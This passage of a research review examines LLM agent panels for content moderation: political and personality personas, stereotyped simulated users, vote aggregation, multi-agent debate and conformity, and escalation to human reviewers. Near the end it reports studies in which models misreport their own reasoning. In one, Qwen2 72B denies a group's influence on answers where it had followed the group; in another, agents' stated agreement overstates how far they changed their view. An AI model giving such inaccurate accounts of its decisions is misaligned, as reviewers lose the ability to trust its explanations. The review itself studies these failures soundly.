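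The agents also share the base model's gaps in knowledge. If the model doesn't recognise a coded insult, prompting an agent to consider harm can't make it weigh the harm the insult does. A prompt may also determine an agent's vote regardless of the post. An agent told to protect expression may pass nearly everything, and one told to prevent harm may flag nearly everything, so moderators would learn nothing about the post from their disagreement. A platform can check for this by testing the agents on posts that clearly break the rules and posts that clearly don't. All five agents should get nearly all of these right, and disagree mainly about contested posts.

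### Political personas and hateful memes

A persona can be a short label or a detailed biography. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) proposes testing both kinds and having the model judge each text twice, once as a member of the group the text targets and once as an outsider. Most moderation experiments with personas so far have used political ones.

In *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection*, Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini (2025) tested whether such personas change a model's decisions about memes. They started with PersonaHub, a collection of 200,000 synthetic descriptions of people, and had Idefics3, a small model that reads images and text, answer the Political Compass Test as each persona. The test has 62 statements and places people on two scales, economic left to right and socially libertarian to authoritarian. They then picked 60 personas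 with extreme and consistent answers, 15 from each quarter of the compass, and had the model judge 1,000 posts from each of two datasets as each persona.

The personas' politics made almost no difference to how much they agreed with each other. On the Hateful Memes dataset, Cohen's kappa (the two-judge counterpart of Fleiss' kappa) averaged 0.863 for personas from the same quarter and 0.851 for personas from different quarters. The model may have memorized some of the correct labels in training, which would leave personas little to change. But the two averages were also close, at 0.831 and 0.828, on memes whose labels were apparently not public.

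Civelli and colleagues then took 20 personas from each economic extreme and added an explicit political label to each. Agreement between left and right stayed high on Hateful Memes, at 0.875. On the other dataset, of tweets, it was 0.807 between the sides and about 0.85 within each side. This is weak evidence that politics might matter more for other material, and the study used only one model.

### The same accuracy with different mistakes

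In October 2025, the team published a much larger study, *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*. Six models each took the political test as all 200,000 personas. For each model, the researchers chose 400 extreme personas, either 100 from each quarter of the compass or 200 from each end of the economic axis. Three models, Llama 3.1 in two sizes and Qwen2.5-32B, then judged 10,000 text posts, some attacking groups such as Muslims, women or Black people. The other three judged memes.

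Adding a persona barely changed average accuracy on the text posts, which rose from 0.808 to 0.813 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.780 to 0.783 for Llama-3.1-70B. (One small image model got clearly worse, falling from 0.638 to 0.573.) But Llama-3.1-70B flagged 31.5% of posts with authoritarian-right personas and 36.7% with libertarian-left ones. The published precision and recall can be used to calculate how every 1,000 posts were classified, about 218 of which were hateful.

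| Llama-3.1-70B, per 1,000 posts | Authoritarian-right personas | Libertarian-left personas |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 161 | 182 |
| Hateful posts missed | 57 | 36 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 154 | 185 |
| Total mistakes | 211 | 221 |

With libertarian-left personas, the model caught 21 more hateful posts than with the other set, but it also wrongly flagged 31 more acceptable ones. Accuracy was therefore similar, at 77.9% with the libertarian-left personas and 78.9% with the others, even though the two sets led to different balances between missed harm and wrongful removal.

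This study also tested Idefics3, and the model's results on memes were close to the earlier ones, with an average kappa of 0.863 within quarters and 0.843 between them. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. The stronger effects came from larger models and, above all, from posts about politics.

In the experiment, judging 10,000 posts as 400 personas (four million judgements) took about 25 hours with the smaller models and up to 124 hours with the larger ones, on one or two Nvidia H100 chips. At the slower rate, a panel of five personas could judge about 6,500 posts an hour.

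### Attacks on the left and on the right

The team's most revealing test used 688 Reddit posts that abused political groups, such as liberals, communists, Republicans and conservatives. The dataset's annotators had labelled all of them hateful. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Group attacked | Flagged with left personas | Flagged with right personas | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
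| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% | 2.23 |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% | 1.93 |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% | 0.54 |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% | 0.59 |

The odds of a flag are the chance that the model flags a post divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds ratio divides the odds under left personas by the odds under right personas:

$$\text{OR}=\frac{p_L/(1-p_L)}{p_R/(1-p_R)}$$

For attacks on left-wingers, the odds of a flag were 0.612/0.388, or 1.58, with left personas and 0.414/0.586, or 0.71, with right personas. Dividing 1.58 by 0.71 gives an odds ratio of about 2.23. A ratio above 1 means that the model flagged more with left personas, a ratio below 1 means that it flagged more with right personas, and a ratio of 1 means that the personas made no difference. Left personas led to about 1.5 times as many flags as right personas, a smaller ratio because it compares flag rates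 rather than odds.

With each kind of persona, the model was more likely to flag attacks on that persona's own side. Every post in the test was hateful, so the share flagged is also the model's accuracy. If half the posts had attacked left-wingers and half right-wingers, the model would have classified 62% of them correctly with left personas and 59% with right personas. A platform that saw only these overall figures might conclude that the choice of persona hardly mattered.

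A lower threshold can't explain the pattern either, since it would lead to more flags on attacks against both sides. That is roughly what happened with the smallest text model, Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged more attacks on every group when it had a left persona. In Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, the direction of the difference depended on the target. Agreement was also much lower on these political posts than on the general ones. Llama-3.1-70B's average kappa between personas from different political groups dropped from 0.84 to 0.41.

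The test included no acceptable political posts, so it can't show whether a right-wing persona would also lead the model to remove fair criticism of Republicans. The posts about different groups were not matched for harshness, so comparing two personas on the same posts is safer than comparing attacks on left-wingers with attacks on right-wingers. Comparing the left-wing and right-wing personas also does not show which one moved the model further from its ordinary judgement.

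There is also some doubt about what the political test measures. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed its scoring and found that a model that always picks the first option, "Strongly Disagree", scores 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of a scale from −10 to 10. Random answers average out at the centre. Civelli's team selected personas partly for consistent answers, which reduces random answering but may not remove habits such as always picking the first option.

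Debevc and colleagues tested political personas on eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. The personas had a modest effect on hate-speech detection compared with the model's size or the group under attack. On the political questionnaire, models gave nearly the same answers with a centrist persona as with no persona, so a "centrist" seat on a moderation panel may duplicate the default model. An authoritarian-left persona failed to make most models more authoritarian, so a seat's answers may not reflect its assigned viewpoint.

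### Personality types

Personas can change decisions far more than this without adding a useful viewpoint. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) varied prompts using the Myers–Briggs personality types, which sort people into 16 categories by four pairs of traits. The researchers accept that the scheme has limited scientific validity and used it for convenience.

A group of 293 students and university staff first judged 20 tweets, half of them labelled hate speech and half merely offensive. People with the Myers-Briggs type ESFP called the largest share hate speech, at 67.5%. The five types that called more than 60% of the tweets hate speech all included "feeling" rather than "thinking".

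Four small models then judged three datasets with each of the 16 personas. The most extreme result came from Qwen2.5-7B on 20,620 tweets that were all either hateful or offensive. The model gave opposite answers on 63% of them with the ESFP and ENFP personas, which differ in a single trait. As ESFP, it scored "yes" higher than "no" on every tweet and so flagged them all, which means that as ENFP it passed about 63% of them. Because its ESFP answers did not distinguish between tweets, most of this disagreement is a change of threshold.

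The personas also failed to match people of the same type. Among people, feeling types tended to flag more, but in all four models "thinking" personas raised the score for "yes". When Yuan and colleagues plotted the patterns of decisions, the human types were mostly close together, while Qwen's personas were widely scattered. A team that measured diversity only by counting disagreements would have rated these personas highly despite the mismatch with people. The comparison is rough because the human survey had only 20 tweets, and larger models may behave differently.

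### How much a description reveals

A short description of someone would give even a model that imitated people perfectly only limited information about how that person would judge a text. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten datasets that recorded both annotators' judgements and details about the annotators. Those details usually explained under 10% of the variation in labels, after allowing for differences between the texts. By contrast, similar details explained 72% of the variation in presidential votes.

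Recorded facts about the annotators explained the most variation in ratings, 10.6%, in the toxicity survey that Gordon and colleagues later used for jury learning. Differences between the comments explained about another 24%, leaving some 65% unexplained. This fits the finding from jury learning that an annotator's past ratings improved predictions more than group membership, which is usually all that a persona contains.

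These averages cover many kinds of text, and beliefs can matter much more for particular posts. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, annotators' racist beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation in how racist they found anti-Black posts (the square of the −0.57 correlation). A political persona may therefore be informative about the hostel post but nearly useless for ordinary swearing.

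Hu and Collier also gave six models the annotators' details and asked them to predict individual labels. The gains were statistically significant on some measures, but they were mostly small and varied between models. On the toxicity survey, GPT-4 did slightly worse with the details than without them, while a much weaker model, Llama-2-70b, improved a lot. The details helped most with texts on which many annotators disagreed, but even there the gain was small. These models are old, but newer ones have a related problem.

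### Stereotypes

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer survey questions while imitating real respondents. Each prompt gave a respondent's age, sex, education and similar facts, plus race and politics for the American questions. The researchers then compared how strongly those facts predicted the models' answers and the respondents' own answers.

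Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% among people and up to 67% in the models. Chen and colleagues call the simulated population a caricature. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one, and often more. None of the four models predicted individuals' answers better than a simple table of what people with the same characteristics usually say.

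These were survey questions, and a rule about hate speech might leave less room for exaggeration. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), which is closer to moderation, found that models' endorsement of political messages became markedly more polarised when the models adopted partisan personas. The gap was wider for messages that used persuasion techniques, because left personas endorsed these less than plain messages, while right personas endorsed both about equally.

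Stereotypes also affect how models portray personas. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), five models described themselves as people of various backgrounds. Up to 10.5% of the descriptions for Hispanic personas were not in English, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial group. This matches the stereotype of Hispanic people as permanent foreigners. Descriptions of Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were also less varied than others. A platform that added a Hispanic persona to judge posts about immigration might get a stereotype of an immigrant instead of the views of Hispanic citizens.

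In other experiments, personas barely changed the model's behavior. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) tested demographic personas on three models. Each model's answers were very similar across personas and did not match those of the real groups the personas were supposed to represent. The models tended to flag too much content whichever persona they were given. Personas improved the models' classification of hate speech but made them worse at identifying the words that people had given as reasons for their judgments.

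A persona can affect a model's judgements too much or too little, and a platform can't tell which from the prompt. The platform has to compare the persona's judgements with those of the people the persona describes.

### Plurals and more detailed personas

One possible remedy for caricature is to describe a whole person in the prompt. Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues (2025) built *Plurals*, a software library that can draw these descriptions from the American National Election Studies, a survey of political attitudes. The software picks a real respondent at random, with weights that match the national population, and turns that person's demographics and political positions into a prompt. In a test with two models, detailed liberal personas produced more varied answers than the bare instruction "You are a liberal" in at least 95% of comparisons.

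Plurals also controls which agents see each other's answers. In an ensemble, agents work separately. In a chain, each agent builds on what earlier ones wrote, and in a debate, two agents reply to each other. A graph lets the user choose every connection, so that one agent's opinion can reach several others and carry more weight. Another agent, called a Moderator, can summarise the discussion. A platform could have ten simulated citizens judge the hostel post separately, then have a Moderator report where they disagreed.

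The main experiments tested persuasion. In one, ten simulated conservatives described what they would want from a solar panel company, and a model used their answers to write a product idea. Real conservatives preferred it to an idea written without the group in 88% of comparisons. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the group helped because its members mostly raised practical matters, whereas a model simply asked to appeal to conservatives had produced political clichés, such as a company founded by a veteran. In similar experiments with liberals, the preference was weaker, at 69% of comparisons for charter schools and 66% for homeless shelters. Each experiment had only 20 participants.

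Ashkinaze and colleagues did not test Plurals on moderating posts. In their closest experiment, they instructed a single agent, working without a panel, to refuse only requests that conflicted with one value, such as avoiding environmental harm. The agent made the right decision 91% of the time, but its 360 decisions covered only six different requests. The researchers leave simulated juries for content moderation to future work.

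These experiments show only that people liked the results, not that the simulated conservatives held the opinions of real ones. Detailed personas may well reduce stereotyping, but Chen and colleagues' prompts also combined several facts about each person and still produced caricatures.

### Models trained on different communities' text

Training can give a model information it lacks, which a prompt often can't do. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, training RoBERTa on political text changed how it detected misinformation as well as hate speech. The left-leaning versions were stricter about false stories from right-leaning outlets and less sensitive to those from left-leaning ones.

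*Modular Pluralism* turns this kind of training into a panel. In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), a team based mainly at the University of Washington fine-tuned six copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model. Each copy learned from news or social media with a left, centre or right leaning. When a user asks a question, all six write comments, and a larger main model uses them in one of three ways:

- It summarises all the comments in one answer that covers a range of views.
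- It picks the comment that best fits a requested viewpoint and answers accordingly.
- It reads each comment separately, estimates the probability of each possible answer, and takes a weighted average.

The third option is the closest to a moderation panel. If $d_i$ is the main model's set of probabilities after reading community $i$'s comment, and $w_i$ is that community's weight, the result is

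$$d=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i d_i$$

Suppose three communities with equal weights each comment on the hostel post. After reading each comment, the main model estimates the chance that the post breaks the rules, giving 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, for an average of 0.5. The weights could reflect each community's share of the population, but someone has to choose which population.

In tests on moral questions and opinion surveys, the system covered more values than the main model alone and more closely matched the spread of opinion in different countries. A plain instruction to reflect diverse values worked less well and often produced a formulaic "on one hand, on the other" answer. The design also makes it easy to add a missing perspective. Adding one model trained on African or Asian cultural material brought the system's answers 5% to 7% closer to survey responses from countries on that continent.

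*Modular Pluralism* did not test the moderation of posts. One of its datasets asks about situations such as taking down the forum 4chan, but judging whether a site should exist is a different task from applying a rule to a post. The main model also limits how much the communities can influence the result. On average, its summaries reflected only about half of the community models' comments, and about a third of the sentences contained material that none of those models had supplied. The six community models were also built from one starting model, so they may share its errors.

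Running six extra models takes more computing power than changing a prompt. The researchers argue that several models of 7 billion parameters add little computation when the main model has hundreds of billions. This argument applies less to moderation, where platforms often use small models because they have so many posts to judge. Collecting enough text from a small community can also be difficult, and the text may not represent the community well. Text from a hateful community could be used to train a model in the same way, so a platform still has to decide which communities to include.

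*ModelCitizens* (2025) is a more direct test of community knowledge in moderation. Its dataset has 6,800 social media posts with 40,000 toxicity judgements from people in diverse identity groups. Llama and Gemma models fine-tuned on these judgements did 5.5% better than OpenAI's o4-mini on posts from the same dataset. This is evidence that a small model can learn from communities' labels, although the fine-tuned models had the advantage of training on similar posts. Each model gives a single judgement, so the result does not show that a panel of community models would work. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which examines communities' differing attitudes to reclaimed language, suggests that future work could use small community-specific models to guide platforms' decisions.

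A platform can use models from different developers without extra training, and Fasching and Lelkes found that these models often have different default standards. But the platform doesn't choose how they differ. If one company's model is stricter about attacks on Christians and another's is stricter about attacks on immigrants, using both adds variety but doesn't ensure that any particular viewpoint is represented. The models also share many errors, though usually fewer than copies of one model would.

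### A wider range of views, or caricatures

The results on posts about political groups are the best argument for personas. The larger models' judgements shifted depending on both the persona and the target, a pattern no single threshold could reproduce. A platform that runs only the default model would not learn which of its decisions depend on a political reading of the post. Adding personas lets it find some of them cheaply, before any user complains.

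However, the personas' votes do not necessarily reflect the views of the left and the right. Civelli's team deliberately chose extreme personas to make differences easier to see, and did not compare their votes with judgements of the same posts by real people on each side. The right-wing personas flagged 41% of attacks on left-wingers and 76% of attacks on right-wingers. Because models exaggerate the role of politics in surveys, this gap may be much larger than it would be among real right-wing people. The model may be applying a stereotype that right-wing people protect their own side and ignore abuse of the other.

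Giving a panel equal numbers of left and right personas doesn't guarantee equal protection for the two sides, because one persona may be more partisan than its counterpart. With such a panel, Llama-3.1-70B's average flag rates in the October test would be about 51% for attacks on left-wingers and 70% for attacks on right-wingers, though some of that difference may come from the posts themselves.

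On current evidence, personas are better suited to finding contested posts than to deciding them. Before letting personas vote on posts, a platform could ask a few hundred people from each side to judge the same posts under the same written rule. If conservatives and liberals differ by 10 percentage points on attacks against left-wingers, and their personas differ by 20, the personas exaggerate the disagreement. If the gaps are similar, the platform should still check whether the personas split on the same posts as the people do. Personas that passed both checks would still share the base model's blind spots.

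## Combining judgements and deciding when a person should look

When a panel of five agents votes on a post, the platform needs an aggregation rule to turn the votes into one decision. It can count the votes as they stand, let the agents argue first, or ask a person to review the post when the vote is split.

### One post under different rules

*Knowing When to Escalate*, by Michał Wawer and Jarosław Chudziak of Warsaw University of Technology, gives an example about as ambiguous as the hostel post, a comment complaining that "these people" have lost their grip on reality and "are destroying everything we built". The paper's agents for harm and community norms voted to remove it, while the agents for free expression and law voted to keep it. The paper does not give the vote of the fifth agent, whose prompt stresses context, so this table shows the result for each possible vote.

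| Rule | Context agent votes to remove | Context agent votes to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Remove (3–2) | Keep (2–3) |
| Four of five must vote to remove | Keep | Keep |
| A single vote to remove is enough | Remove | Remove |
| Harm agent's vote counts three times | Remove (5–2) | Remove (4–3) |
| Expression agent's vote counts three times | Keep (3–4) | Keep (2–5) |

Of the rules in the table, the context agent's vote decides the case only under a simple majority. Under that rule, the wording of its prompt matters more than the wording of the other four.

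The platform can also change the result by changing which agents are on the panel, while keeping the same written policy and base model. Without the harm agent, at most two of the remaining four would vote to remove the post, which is not a majority. If the platform dropped the expression agent instead, at most two of the four would vote to keep it. If it replaced the legal agent with one that considers the people under attack, and that agent voted to remove the post, removal would win by at least three votes to two.

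Requiring four votes to remove a post makes keeping it the default. A platform that required four votes to keep a post would remove this one on the same five votes. A platform could also decide automatically only when at least four votes match, and send the rest to a person. Some rules depend on who agrees as well as how many. Community Notes, for example, requires support from raters who usually disagree with each other.

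### How the rule changes the mistakes

The choice of rule determines how many wrongful removals a platform accepts to catch more violations. Suppose each agent votes to remove 10% of acceptable posts and 80% of violating ones. The next table compares agents whose errors are independent with agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 because, as in the earlier example, they share one answer on 60% of posts.

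| Votes needed to remove | Acceptable posts removed (independent) | Violating posts removed (independent) | Acceptable posts removed (correlated) | Violating posts removed (correlated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41.0% | 99.97% | 22.4% | 88.0% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 94.2% | 6.3% | 85.7% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 73.7% | 6.0% | 77.5% |

With independent agents, requiring four votes instead of three reduces wrongful removals from about 0.86% of acceptable posts to about 0.05%. With correlated agents, the rate falls only from 6.3% to 6.0%, because a stricter voting rule doesn't prevent mistakes that the agents share. The panel still misses more violations than it would if three votes were enough.

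A platform can also weight the votes, either by how reliable each agent is or by how much it values what that agent considers. Reliability has a standard formula. If judges err independently, both answers are equally likely beforehand and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability p is

$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20. Five agents that are each right 60% of the time have a combined weight of 2.03, so the more accurate agent outvotes them.

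On contested posts, however, p depends on whose labels count as correct, and the formula gives the most weight to whichever agent agrees most often with the annotators. Counting the harm agent three times is instead a policy choice to value preventing harm over free expression, and an accuracy figure can't justify it.

### Letting the agents argue

A vote discards the agents' reasons. In a debate, each agent first answers alone, then reads the other agents' answers and reasons before answering again. After a fixed number of rounds, the majority answer is usually taken as the final one.

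Some designs resemble a trial, with a prosecutor, a defender and a judge. *Breaking Event Rumor Detection via Stance-Separated Multi-Agent Debate* (2024) uses this design to check rumours. Two agents take opposite sides and reply to each other for a limited number of rounds. If they do not agree, a judge agent reads each side's last reply and chooses the conclusion with the better logic and evidence.

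For the hostel post, a prosecutor would argue that "send every one of them back" is a call for exclusion, and a defender would argue that it is a demand about asylum policy. Assigning these roles guarantees that both arguments are made, whereas an ordinary panel might miss one. But the judge still has to decide which argument is stronger, so a judge with a narrow view of harm can decide every case the same way.

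PREDICT, which Park and colleagues published in 2024, applies debate to hate speech. Its agents reason under different guidelines, so they can disagree even if they weigh harm and freedom alike. This could help a platform that is still choosing its rule. Once the platform has published a policy, though, an agent that applies another definition of hate speech is not enforcing what users agreed to.

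*MV-Debate* (2025) looks for hateful memes, sarcasm and misinformation. Four agents examine a post from specialised angles for up to three rounds, while other agents judge, reflect on and summarise the discussion.

Debate can be much more accurate than asking one model once. In *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), Estornell and Liu ran ordinary ten-round debates among six copies of GPT-3.5. Accuracy rose from 80% to 84% on yes-or-no questions and from 53% to 88% on arithmetic, but only from 73% to 74% on high-school exam questions. These gains combine the effects of arguing and of having six answers to choose from.

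*Debate or Vote* (2025) separated the effect of voting from that of discussion by counting the agents' votes before any discussion. On seven benchmarks, this vote mostly did as well as a full debate. The paper also models debate as a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current one. In that model, a round of debate changes individual agents' beliefs but does not, on average, move them closer to the right answer.

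Agents also change their answers when nobody argues with them. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five GPT-4o agents reconsider exam questions they had disagreed on, without seeing each other's answers. The agents changed 37% of their answers. Reading the others' full reasoning made individual agents more accurate, but a majority vote taken afterwards was no more accurate than one taken after private reflection, and the exchange used 57% more tokens.

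However, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* that a majority vote can fail even when some judges have the correct answer. They propose a debate in which the judges refine their answers together. This helps if the majority recognises that the minority has the better argument, but agents in the minority often give in to the majority instead.

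### Giving in to the majority

Estornell and Liu explain why with a formula for how a model answers after reading other agents' replies:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, replies})\propto\sum_{\theta}P(\text{answer}\mid\theta)\,P(\text{question}\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(z_j\mid\theta)$$

Here θ is a possible interpretation of the question and $z_j$ is the reply from agent j. Everything before the product is what the model would have used on its own, and the product is the influence of the other agents.

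Suppose a model, judging alone, favours the harmless interpretation of a post containing a reclaimed slur by 4 to 1. Five other agents call the post an attack, and the model treats each of their replies as twice as likely if the post really is one. The odds that the post is harmless fall to 4/2⁵, or 1 to 8, so the model now strongly favours the wrong interpretation. This calculation treats every reply as independent evidence, even if all five come from copies of one model that never learned the slur's newer meaning.

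Estornell and Liu prove that as a panel of identical models grows, the chance that another round of debate changes their most likely interpretation approaches zero. They also prove that expected accuracy falls as more models share a misconception.

As a remedy, Estornell and Liu edit the replies between rounds. Their system keeps the replies that differ most from one another and those most relevant to the question, and has a model correct errors. With these changes, the six GPT-3.5 agents scored 79% on the exam questions, up from 74% with ordinary debate. Six copies of Llama 2 or Llama 3 also gained five points, while six copies of Mistral gained one. Dropping near-identical replies also gives a minority opinion more influence, whether it reflects a real viewpoint or one agent's confusion.

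*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) measured conformity in 11 models on 3,299 reasoning questions. Each model answered alone, then again after six other agents had all given the same wrong answer. The largest models from five families abandoned an average of 23.5% of their correct answers. This rose to 31.3% when the six agents had been right in earlier rounds.

Distrust caused even more errors. When the six agents had been wrong in earlier rounds but now gave the right answer, the models wrongly answered 47.2% of the questions they had answered correctly on their own. A panel that discusses one post after another could develop either problem, so the agents should start each post without a record of earlier discussions.

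Telling models to think independently does not reliably stop them from abandoning correct answers. Weng and colleagues asked models to double-check their answers. In the test where the other agents had earned trust, Llama 3 70B then abandoned 22.8% of its correct answers, down from 44.4%, but Qwen2 72B abandoned 45.0%, up from 30.5%.

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) compared votes before and after two rounds of debate. They tested ten groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three sets of questions. Debate lowered the group's accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons and raised it in nine, although many of the changes were small. On exam questions, accuracy fell from 40% to 28% in a group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents, but rose from 57.8% to 63.4% in a group with one agent from each model, so mixing models sometimes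 helped.

In these debates, agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse, and were most likely to do so when no other agent agreed with them. Wynn and colleagues then told the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not significantly reduce the harmful changes.

Groups can also agree too soon because nobody mentions the crucial fact. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) uses 65 tasks built so that the facts known to every agent favour a wrong choice, and each agent also holds a private fact. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. Only one agent knows that a dam is about to release water towards the bridge, and another knows that a fire is blocking a truck near the tunnel.

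Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The agents could use a private fact once one of them had shared it, but they tended to settle on what everyone already knew. People had a milder form of the problem in a smaller test on three of the tasks, where human groups chose correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

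This matters for moderation if a platform gives its agents different information, such as the thread to one and the speaker's history to another. The platform can avoid the problem by giving every agent the same information, or by requiring each agent to list its facts before any of them votes. Li and colleagues found that a simple structured communication protocol improved results substantially.

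Many of the models in these tests are now old, but the problem remains. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) finds that a modest bias in each agent, combined with a tendency to conform, can lock a whole group into the biased answer. Mixing different agents reduces this effect. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examines the internal activity of four models and finds that agents that gave in to a majority still represented the premise of their original answer, so their expressed agreement overstated how far they had changed. When one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, could not see its earlier answer, it gave in 89% of the time instead of 8%.

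Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with a right answer. A contested post has no agreed answer that could help show whether an agent that switched sides found a better argument or just followed the others. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) notes that existing methods can't tell these cases apart even on factual questions. *Diagnostic Study of LLM Multi-Agent Debates* argues for evaluating how a debate unfolded as well as its outcome, especially when there is no agreed answer.

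For moderation, the safest use of debate is probably to prepare cases for a human reviewer. The platform would record every agent's vote before any discussion and give the reviewer those first votes, along with the best argument for each side. If it kept only the final votes, a 3–2 split that became unanimous during discussion could reach the reviewer as a unanimous recommendation.

### Escalating posts by the kind of disagreement

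Wawer and Chudziak leave out the debate and use the agents' disagreement to decide which posts a person should see. They took the idea of comparing agents' written reasons from *Disagreement as Data* (2026). In that paper, agents sorted material for education research, and differences in their reasoning helped identify the cases that needed a human. Wawer and Chudziak's moderation method has four steps.

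1. **Collect separate judgements.** The five agents, which differ only in their prompts, each interpret the post, list what matters, weigh the competing values and vote to keep or remove it.
2. **Compare the reasons.** Another model converts each agent's text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system then measures how similar the vectors are for each of the ten pairs of agents and averages the results.
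3. **Compare the votes.** The panel counts as agreeing if at least four of the five agents vote the same way.
4. **Assign a state.** Reasons count as similar if their average similarity is at least 0.72. Combining this with the votes gives four possible states.

In symbols, if $r_i$ is agent i's written reasoning and "sim" is the similarity of two vectors, the average for a post x is

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j}\text{sim}(r_i,r_j)$$

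In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) attach a default action to each state. If agents describe a post differently and reach different conclusions, the system looks for more context, because the agents may not have understood the post in the same way. If they describe it similarly but still disagree on the conclusion, a person should decide, because the agents may be weighing the same considerations differently. A platform can override the defaults, for example by escalating any post that raises a legal issue.

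The October test used 1,000 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which keeps each annotator's ratings. This table combines the test's results with the default actions from the earlier paper. Human disagreement measures how widely the annotators' ratings varied, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agents' reasons | Agents' votes | Posts | Average human disagreement | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
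| Different | At least four agree | 197 | 0.34 | Decide automatically and keep the different explanations |
| Similar | At least four agree | 41 | 0.59 | Decide automatically |
| Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 | Look for more context |
| Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 | Escalate to a person |

The example post about people "destroying everything we built" was in the last group. The agents all detected the reference to a group, the degrading language and the political context, but weighted them differently. The annotators were also divided, with a disagreement score of 0.82.

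### How well the method predicts human disagreement

The main test was whether the method could pick out the quarter of posts on which annotators disagreed most. Its ROC AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Vote entropy, which measures only how evenly the votes split, scored 0.66, and using only the difference between the agents' reasons scored 0.68. A supervised model trained on human disagreement on 200 other posts scored 0.73.

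With about 250 high-disagreement posts in the sample, an ROC AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the new method and the supervised one are indistinguishable. That is a good result for the new method, which uses human labels only to set its thresholds, on 200 posts. Its advantage over counting votes is probably real but modest. Wawer and Chudziak ran the agents only once per configuration, so the figures also leave out any variation between runs.

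The advantage disappeared when all five agents had the same prompt, so sampling one model five times did not help. With different prompts, the method's F1 was 0.59, 0.08 higher than using the difference between reasons alone. With identical prompts, it was 0.50, 0.01 lower. Dropping the harm agent reduced F1 from 0.59 to 0.53, and dropping the expression agent reduced it to 0.54. Adding two more perspectives raised it only to 0.60. The results were similar when Claude 4.5 Sonnet or MiniMax M3 replaced GPT-5.4-Nano as the base model.

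Different prompts can also create disagreement that has little to do with the post. At least four of the five agents agreed on only 238 of the 1,000 posts. If they had voted at random, with even odds of keeping or removing each post, at least four would have agreed on about 375. Difficult posts alone can't explain a figure below that, so the prompts must have inclined some agents to remove posts and others to keep them.

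For this reason, a split vote from this panel is weak evidence that a post is contested. Besides testing the prompts on clear cases, a platform could find out how each agent usually votes. A reviewer would then learn more from the free-expression agent's vote to remove a post than from the harm agent's.

Annotators disagreed far more about the 41 posts on which agents agreed for similar reasons (0.59) than about posts on which agents agreed for different reasons (0.34). This is harder to explain, because posts on which agents agree for similar reasons seem the safest to automate. The earlier test, on 600 posts from the same corpus, had the same pattern, with scores of 0.64 for the 24 posts with similar reasons and 0.35 for the 118 with different reasons. The groups are small, but the repeated pattern makes chance a less likely explanation.

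Perhaps five agents on one base model give similar reasons when they share a misreading. Agreement may be more reliable when the agents reach it in different ways. Whatever the cause, a cautious platform would check a sample of these posts before automating decisions on them, and sending all 41 to reviewers would add little work.

The method also assumes that the written reasons reflect what drove the votes, but the model may have composed them to justify a vote it was going to give anyway. Weng and colleagues found a clear sign of this problem when they asked Qwen2 72B to explain 260 answers on which it had followed the group. It denied the group's influence in 253 of them, while Llama 3 70B acknowledged it in 160 of 254.

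A more basic weakness of the similarity score is that it measures wording and topic rather than logic. "This post attacks a protected group" and "this post does not attack a protected group" could have similar vectors even though they contradict each other. The system might then mistake a disagreement about what the post means for a disagreement about values.

Even a correct diagnosis of why the agents disagree would not show why people disagree. In the example post, it is unclear who "these people" are. Annotators who imagined a government would probably be more lenient than those who imagined an ethnic minority, even if they had the same values. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge this and describe the method as a way to find complex cases rather than to explain them.

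Their target also differs from what a platform needs. Annotators recorded their own impressions of each comment without applying a platform's policy, so they can disagree about a post even when the rules give a clear answer. No professional moderators took part, and nobody has tested whether escalating posts that annotators disagree about leads to better or faster decisions.

### The review load

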